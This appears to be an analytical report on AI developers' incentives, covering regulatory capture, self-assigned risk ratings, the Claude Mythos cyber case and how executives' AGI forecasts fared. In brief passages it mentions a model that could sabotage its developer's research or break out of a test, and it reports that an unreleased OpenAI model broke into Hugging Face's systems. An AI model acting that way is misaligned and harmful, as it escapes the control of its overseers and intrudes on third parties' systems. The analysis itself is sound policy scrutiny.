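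Developers defend these clauses by arguing that caution by one company may achieve little, or even backfire. Anthropic argues that if it paused while careless competitors continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Google DeepMind argues that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

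This reasoning works best for misuse, since a criminal who can't get help from one company's model can turn to another's. It is much weaker for dangers that arise inside a company. Poor security at a rival does not make a developer's own model less likely to sabotage the developer's research or break out of a test. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Its release rule for models that can automate AI research does not list other companies' protections as a consideration, although its security rule still does. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its areas, including self-improvement.

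Having a reason to disparage rivals is not evidence that a company has done so. OpenAI had an opportunity to disparage its rivals in August 2026, when it was deciding how to handle a dangerous new model called Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead describes tighter controls, a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models, and a larger training run that remained on hold. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. A company concerned only with staying ahead would have avoided the great cost and delay that OpenAI says the security work caused.

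### Models kept inside the company

Competition can also lead a developer to disclose less than it can do. A leading developer may stay silent to avoid spurring rivals on, as in Ding's model. A developer may also keep an AI system private because it is still testing the system, cannot afford to run it for millions of users, or considers it too dangerous. Outsiders who judge the company by its products will then underestimate its capabilities.

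On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The company confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). For nearly four weeks, OpenAI's products were a poor guide to its strongest model's abilities, though readers of the August notice knew that the model might have reached the Critical threshold.

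OpenAI published that notice the day after reaching its conclusion, so it was not being secretive about it. But besides Astra, OpenAI had another powerful unreleased model that summer, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also had not released its stronger Model 2.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed. The 30 days run from that conclusion, not from the end of training, and Anthropic decides what counts as a significant increase. A model that is much better at mathematics or office work, but does not pose significantly greater risks of either kind, need not appear in a risk report until its release.

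Even a modest delay in releasing models can distort outside forecasts. Suppose that the longest task AI can complete doubles every four months, and that developers keep each new model private for six months. The best internal model can then handle tasks nearly three times as long as the best public one can, and anyone who extends the public trend will predict each new ability six months later than it first appears internally. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, outsiders see only eight months' progress in that year. The doubling time then appears to be six months, so progress seems to be slowing even though the internal pace hasn't changed.

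Secrecy can also lead people to overestimate a company, because outsiders can't test its claims about a model they can't use. And it weakens promises that depend on rivals' progress. For example, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, but such evidence is very hard to get while its competitors keep their best models private.

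## Regulation: reasons to overstate danger and reasons to understate it

In 2025 and 2026, the largest AI developers had reasons both to overstate danger and to understate it. A developer can gain from alarming the public if governments respond with rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, but it can also gain from reassuring the public if a high risk rating would force it to delay a product.

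### How a costly rule can pay

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. The firm profits if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's cost per unit. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year, which is $2 per subscriber for a company with 10 million subscribers and $40 for a company with 500,000. If small companies raise their prices or close, and the market price rises by $10 a year, the large company earns an extra $80 million a year,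 provided it keeps its subscribers. If the price rises by only $1, the large company loses $10 million.

The price will probably rise very little if the large company's main rivals are also large. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mostly with one another, and a rule that costs each of them $2 per subscriber gives none of them much advantage. The argument is stronger for rules that affect a different kind of product, such as open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that gives away its weights can't monitor users or cut off a dangerous one, so it might find it impossible to obey a law that required monitoring, while closed developers could comply cheaply.

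Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) argued that regulation often has two kinds of supporters. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers quietly supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether alcohol was harmful. An AI developer could be both kinds of supporter at once, sincerely worried about AI and likely to profit from its regulation.

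### Sacks, Sharka and Shoker

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws he thought was hurting startups. He has also dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News.

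Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, the company the European Union picked to build an open-source frontier model, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Sharka said that the technology has reached a plateau, that developers train their models to produce the frightening behaviour, and that talk of doom props up share prices while the companies try to build something that matches their claims. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears came from private tests of models Sharka had never seen.

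Outside tests contradict the claim of a plateau. The British government's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models or shares, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level security tasks. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. Sharka cited his years of experience building AI systems but gave no evidence of what executives at the two companies privately believe. His claim about share prices repeats Burry's argument, which doesn't depend on a plateau.

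Shoker's complaint that existential risk draws attention away from present harms could be true even if every warning were sincere and accurate. The neglected subjects include the use of AI in war, the environmental impact of data centres, mass surveillance and hacking incidents. *AGI Hype*, an online essay, connects this neglect to incentives, arguing that companies do best when lawmakers concentrate on AGI. If AGI never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI with few rules on copyright, transparency or concentrated power. If it does arrive, today's business models may stop making sense anyway, so the companies have less at stake in the rules.

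One reader replied that policy should depend on whether AGI is near, not on who gains from the prediction. The same reader thought many present and future harms have similar causes, so rules against present harms might reduce both. Legislators can also regulate both, as the EU's AI Act does. Shoker's point is strongest where time and attention are scarce, but showing that concern about extinction had displaced another subject would require finding a rule that failed for lack of attention.

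### What the companies lobbied for

Most large developers campaigned against expensive rules, which suggests that regulatory capture was not their main motive. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties, and the governor vetoed it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws. That August its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict rules.

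Altman's position has changed more than once. In May 2023 he proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By July 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). The three agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing faded when American lawmakers began to write binding bills, which looks more like a wish to avoid costs than a plan to impose them on rivals, though he may have sincerely changed his mind as models improved.

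Anthropic's support for state regulation seems to fit the capture theory better, but the law it endorsed would not raise small rivals' costs. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in September the company endorsed California's SB 53, a weaker successor to the vetoed bill. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks. In the example above, the large company would pay its $2 per subscriber and the small one would pay nothing.

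This reply does not rule out a subtler version of the capture argument. SB 53 mostly requires things that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did, such as publishing a safety framework, so the law adds little to their work, and supporting it may help them avoid a more burdensome one. This version is closer to Stigler's claim that industries shape regulation than to the idea that they use it to destroy competitors. It would give developers a reason to call the danger manageable as well as serious.

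The dispute over open models offers better evidence for the capture theory. In July 2026 Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter supporting open models, but Anthropic did not. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending the closed business model that all three companies depend on. Amodei denied ever calling for a ban on open models and described less capable ones as "a public good". He still wanted tighter controls on what makes powerful models dangerous, including exports of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. Those controls would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors, but a company that sincerely feared misuse would also want them.

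Calls for a joint slowdown raise a similar problem. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that many people suspected ulterior motives. Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because less competition lets them charge more. Developers could also save billions of dollars if they agreed to train new models less often. Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" their cooperation. Companies sincerely concerned about safety would need the same permission as a cartel, so it matters who would supervise the agreement and whether new competitors could enter the market.

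AI companies disagreed about some rules. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides in Illinois over liability for catastrophes caused by AI, which Fortune called their "latest battleground". Warning about AI was also unlikely to win favours from the federal government that year, because President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

Many people who would gain nothing from such rules also think AI is dangerous, including academics in the survey Alexander cited, so regulatory capture can't explain their warnings. Bengio, for example, called for urgent international cooperation after Anthropic described Mythos's abilities in April.

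Some people who dismiss the danger have financial interests too. Jensen Huang, who has said he never worries about AI, runs Nvidia, and a slowdown would reduce its chip sales. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Sharka sells a product that competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit their reassurances.

### What a high rating costs

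A developer that rates its own model as dangerous may have to test it further, protect it better or keep it off the market. The most important rules here are the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | Main coverage | What depends on the developer's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Little, since the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks in any case |
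| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Whether they may proceed, and whether they need outside evaluators |
| SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations | Whatever safeguards their own published frameworks promise |
| RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |

The AI Act presumes that a model above its computing threshold poses systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect society as a whole. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but rating the model safe is not enough to avoid the presumption. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but outsiders can estimate it from the hardware and training time, so it is harder to misstate than a rating.

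A company that signs the Code of Practice must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and may continue developing or selling the model only if it is. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this step for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. A low risk rating therefore saves time and money, and makes an outsider less likely to discover that the rating was too low.

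California's law instead requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Because the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, it largely decides what it must do if it honestly rates a model as highly dangerous. It could set the thresholds high or promise little, though readers of the framework could see this.

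New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version dropped that ban and followed California's approach. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California, so they have a reason to classify borderline incidents as minor.

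Strict rules can make ratings less honest when developers rate their own models. Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month, and a rating above the threshold would delay its release by two months. A tiny change in the assessment that brings the rating below the threshold is then worth $1 billion. A false rating gains nearly all its value to the developer when it crosses the threshold, whereas a false forecast date gains value gradually as it moves further from the truth. Developers are most tempted to understate danger when a model is close to the threshold, which is also where the evidence is most ambiguous.

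A cluster of AI models just below a capability threshold would suggest that developers were rating their models as less capable than they are. Tax economists use a similar test when they look for incomes that bunch just below the point where a tax bill jumps. There are too few models so far for a convincing test, and developers could also produce a cluster honestly by weakening a model's dangerous abilities until it fell below the threshold.

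OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating in September 2026 and accepted expensive safeguards, though it could have argued that the evidence was unclear. This suggests that developers don't always understate danger when a high rating is expensive. But a developer might also choose a high rating because it expects a false low one to harm it more if an accident later exposed it.

### A forecast the EU requires

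Developers usually choose whether to publish a timeline, but the EU's Code of Practice requires one. Each signatory must define tiers of systemic risk by what its models can do, including at least one tier that none of its models has reached. It must then estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

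The forecast is a legal duty only in a limited sense, because the AI Act itself doesn't require it and signing the Code is voluntary. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it is obeying the Act, and companies that don't sign must find another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the forecasting requirement.

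The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and signatories may draw on surveys and forecasts they produce with other developers. A range of one to six years would be almost useless, but a distribution that put a 40% chance on reaching the next tier within a year would be much better, because an official could compare a series of such forecasts with what happened. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, so their estimates could eventually form such a series.

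A signatory forecasting when its model will reach a given tier has reasons to give a date earlier or later than it expects. An early date may lead officials to ask why safeguards aren't ready, while a late one could make the company look negligent if the model reaches the tier sooner. The company also defines the tier, and a loose definition would make the forecast easier to meet.

The European Commission's AI Office receives the full framework, but the public may get only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials can therefore compare the full framework with what the company tells investors, which most outsiders can't do. Suppose a company tells investors that AI will automate its research within a year, but tells the AI Office to expect the corresponding tier in three to five years. Unless the definitions differ, at least one of the statements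 is misleading. This is the fourth test for shading, applied to a document that the company did not write for investors. The test works only if officials look for such differences, and a company that expects them to look may give both audiences the same shaded date.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

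Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic couldn't publish the details without helping criminals. For many flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that the company had written the document by April and didn't invent it later, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

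Some experts thought the announcement was mostly publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused Anthropic of a routine of "scare, hype, release" and compared it with OpenAI's handling of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, when Amodei worked there. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it in full nine months later. Daniel Stenberg had more direct evidence as the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that his team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier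 AI tools.

New flaws were unusually hard to find in Curl because many people and programs had already searched the code. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so even a much better model might have found little more. Stenberg acknowledged that Mythos might do better elsewhere, and he praised AI scanners in general.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had very different results. It fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox after a search with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. After a search with an early version of Mythos, it fixed 271, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this an "extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the search, but it had little reason to fix flaws in its own product that weren't real.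 The comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the two searches may have differed in length and effort.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim, since Anthropic had made an exception for the most skilled people. The advance was mainly in speed and quantity.

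The best independent test came from the AI Security Institute, which gave Mythos a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

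By the end of April the institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) pointed out that the institute had found it comparable to Anthropic's model, although anyone could already use GPT-5.5. This supports Anthropic's account of how far AI had advanced, but makes its own model look less exceptional. It also means that, within weeks, OpenAI had released something close to a capability that may have been too dangerous to release.

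Part of the disagreement came from confusion over versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some tests used an early Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. When the AI Security Institute tested a newer version, it completed the network simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in Mythos's favour about 18% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. But the newer version also completed the industrial simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

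The measurements support most of Anthropic's claims about the model's ability, but Stenberg's results are a reason for caution about the company's vulnerability counts. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl another 45 reported vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought the service labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. The service had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it had not presented them as serious, and curl's team had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg also did not know which model the service used. Curl's confirmation rate of 11% can't be applied to Anthropic's totals for other software, but it shows why a count of flaws is more informative after maintainers have checked them.

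None of this settles why Anthropic restricted Mythos. Limiting access meant giving up sales, which a company interested only in publicity might not have done. But the announcement brought Anthropic enormous attention, and fear of AI that finds software flaws creates demand for AI tools to repair them. By June Anthropic was selling Claude Security, which scans software and suggests repairs. In April it had also said it hoped to release similar models widely once it had better safeguards, so a later release would not show that the original caution was false.

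Anthropic also attached a forecast to the case. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class" models within six to 12 months, or by June 2027 at the latest. OpenAI's Astra had apparently passed that level by September. But the forecast was about many companies, and Anthropic did not define a Mythos-class model precisely enough for outsiders to count how many others had one.

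## How developers' timelines have fared against events and outside forecasters

By December 2026, the dates in some of the developers' best-known forecasts had passed. Several of those dates had been too early, most clearly in forecasts of how quickly businesses would use AI. But independent forecasters, who had much less to gain from any particular date, also made large errors, and they often underestimated technical progress.

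### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires the forecaster's original words, the forecast's deadline, a rule for deciding whether it came true, and someone other than the forecaster to apply that rule. Executives rarely provide the rule or name someone else to apply it.

According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei predicted on March 10, 2025, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant by September at the latest. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code. This second statement only raised a possibility, so no outcome could prove it wrong. Three days later, a photo caption in an article by Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, replaced "may" with "will".

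Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and Fore took him to mean everyone's. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* counted only Anthropic's own code, a reading more favourable to him. It also counted mainly code that staff had merged into a shared codebase, because AI can produce any number of small, single-use scripts. AI's share of the code written at Anthropic in October 2025 was about 50% without those scripts and probably closer to 90% than to 50% with them.

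Amodei, by contrast, said in October 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and said it wasn't uniform. Outsiders cannot fully check his claim or Redwood Research's lower figure, which is based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

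A single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster. Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood Research read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A critic who had put the chance of failure at 80% would have given the actual outcome 2.3 times as much probability as Amodei did on that reading. Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the critic by about 70 to 30.

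### Six claims and what happened

The table covers widely quoted, dated claims made in 2024 and 2025 by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. This selection favours striking claims, which journalists like to revisit when they fail, so the table can't show how often executives are wrong. For example, Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI's systems would make "small new discoveries" by 2026. Few people have revisited that forecast, although AI at a rival company has since made a very large discovery.

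| Claim | Due | Technical capability | Use in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | No claim |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met, mainly in coding | Little sign of it by the deadline |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Late, even at Anthropic | Missed by a wide margin |
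| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI", equal to Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open | No claim |
| Hassabis, August 2025: AGI in perhaps five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Still open | No claim |
| Altman, October 2025: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | No claim |

Musk's claim is the easiest to judge. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the best model METR had measured by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Many people can finish such tasks more reliably.

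Altman's forecast about agents had no such clear test, because he said only that they "may" join the workforce and nobody had defined what that meant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the company's median researcher used coding agents "only in modest amounts". If agents had not yet changed the working day of a typical OpenAI researcher, they had probably not changed the output of many ordinary companies.

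The code forecast fared better at Anthropic than elsewhere. In January 2026 most other businesses were using AI for about 20% to 40% of their code, according to Fortune (2026), which still judged Amodei largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities. The published numbers for Anthropic are hard to reconcile. Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, said in January that "pretty much 100%" of its code was AI-generated, according to another Fortune (2026) article. But the company's own figure for May, cited in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*, was that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into production. Cherny may have been counting differently. The company's figure is the more careful one, and it does not establish that Anthropic had passed 90% even 14 months after the forecast.

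In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a window that closes in a few months. That same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would take another two, three or "maybe four" years, and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. His range, March 2027 to March 2029, barely overlapped with his company's. Because both statements were public, carelessness is a likelier explanation than a plan to tell two audiences different things. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2027 will get a different result depending on which statement they use.

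The evidence so far is mixed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The community around Lean, a computer language for checking every step of a proof, certified it the next day. Few Nobel Prize winners have done anything harder. Also on November 20, METR published tests that depended more on judgement. Its staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's forecast covered "most disciplines", and nobody has said how many disciplines that is or how to test them.

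Hassabis has given longer and vaguer ranges. In January 2025 he called AGI "probably a handful of years away", quoted in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*. In August he said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. A "handful" could mean five, so he may not have changed his mind.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern is a better case study than AGI because the company set a date, explained the goal in advance and then published evidence that it had succeeded. In an October 2025 post, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of having the intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. "We may totally fail at this goal," he added. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research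 intern* reports that he called the date "plausible" on a livestream. These qualifications are unusually frank for a chief executive, but they also meant that missing the date would have done him little harm.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

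OpenAI had previously described the goal somewhat differently. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the intern to handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. By March 2026 he was describing a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). OpenAI had therefore set the length of the tasks at least six months before the deadline. However, the September definition doesn't mention proposing experiments, and OpenAI acknowledged that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. A system could meet the September definition without meeting the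 October one, though the October version is a journalist's paraphrase and may be looser or stricter than what Pachocki meant.

The most quoted piece of evidence was that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreported this as more than three days of research output for each human day. OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran. An agent that runs day and night logs three eight-hour workdays every 24 hours, whether it makes a discovery or repeats the same mistake. OpenAI would get a ratio of 3.1 if each researcher at work kept slightly more than one agent running around the clock.

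Other figures are better evidence of how well the agents performed. OpenAI found that their success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on such tasks, excluding them would make the agents look more capable.

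The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. That might reflect better agents, but OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had grown a lot too, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such numbers.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and judged the result itself. The article described the figures as probably accurate, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as a research intern. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. By that standard OpenAI met its goal two months early, but it may have been late if an intern has to suggest the next experiment without help.

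OpenAI could have avoided much of this argument by choosing 50 past intern projects in October 2025 and asking outsiders to grade agents' and people's work on them without knowing which was which. An outside assessor such as METR has no deadline of its own to meet, but its assessment can still leave doubts. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

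The same problem will arise with OpenAI's larger goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2025 Altman said the company wanted to build one and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI still has time to publish the definition and name a judge before anyone knows the result.

### What the outside panel expected in 2025

Developers' timelines can be compared with forecasts from the LEAP panel, whose members mostly don't run AI companies. The panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

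LEAP's experts expected much slower change than the leading executives did. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In August Musk agreed with a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030. Past trends implied growth of 6.8%, so the experts expected AI to eliminate some jobs, but far fewer than Amodei and Musk described.

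The panel also provides a rough check on whether the whole industry is unusually optimistic. LEAP compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff in 408 pairings. Only 32 of these, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Industry staff did not systematically expect faster progress than economists. If these staff are typical of the industry, something specific to executives must explain the executives' short timelines. Executives may be shading their forecasts, they may know things that their staff don't, or the most optimistic people may be the ones who end up running AI companies. The check is weak, though, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

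### The disputed scenario question

One of LEAP's first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and a household robot can make coffee. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was already close to AGI (*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, 2025). The critic argued that respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that fitted, and that the choices might have led others to think rapid progress was normal.

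A member of the research team replied that respondents had only to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher added that some panellists had the opposite complaint and thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critic was not persuaded and pointed to the institute's earlier work on human extinction. When the institute asked people for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

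The critic also found a plainer mistake. LEAP had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, which can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote share is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%, which is close to the expert's probability. But if rapid progress were harder to recognise, so that only 50% of the panel would choose that scenario if it happened, the expected share would be 34%.

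In December 2025 the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Before the correction, a reader could have compared a "23% chance" of rapid progress with the executives' forecasts and concluded that experts thought the executives were probably wrong. The question didn't measure whether experts thought this, though they may well have.

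In the slow scenario for 2030, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. That description was out of date in mathematics by November 2026. The critic may still be right that the scenario was too ambitious about robots, since forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect the kind of household robots it describes until 2032. A single scenario that covers mathematics, music and household robots will be too fast in some fields and too slow in others.

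### The panel in spring 2026

In LEAP's eighth survey, conducted in April and May 2026, experts expected AI to matter more than they had nine months earlier. Respondents rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a seven and electricity is an eight. Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed.

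The experts' AGI timelines remained far longer than the executives'. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected AGI in 2050 if that happened. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised this as a median forecast of 2050, but that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the typical expert's overall timeline was probably longer.

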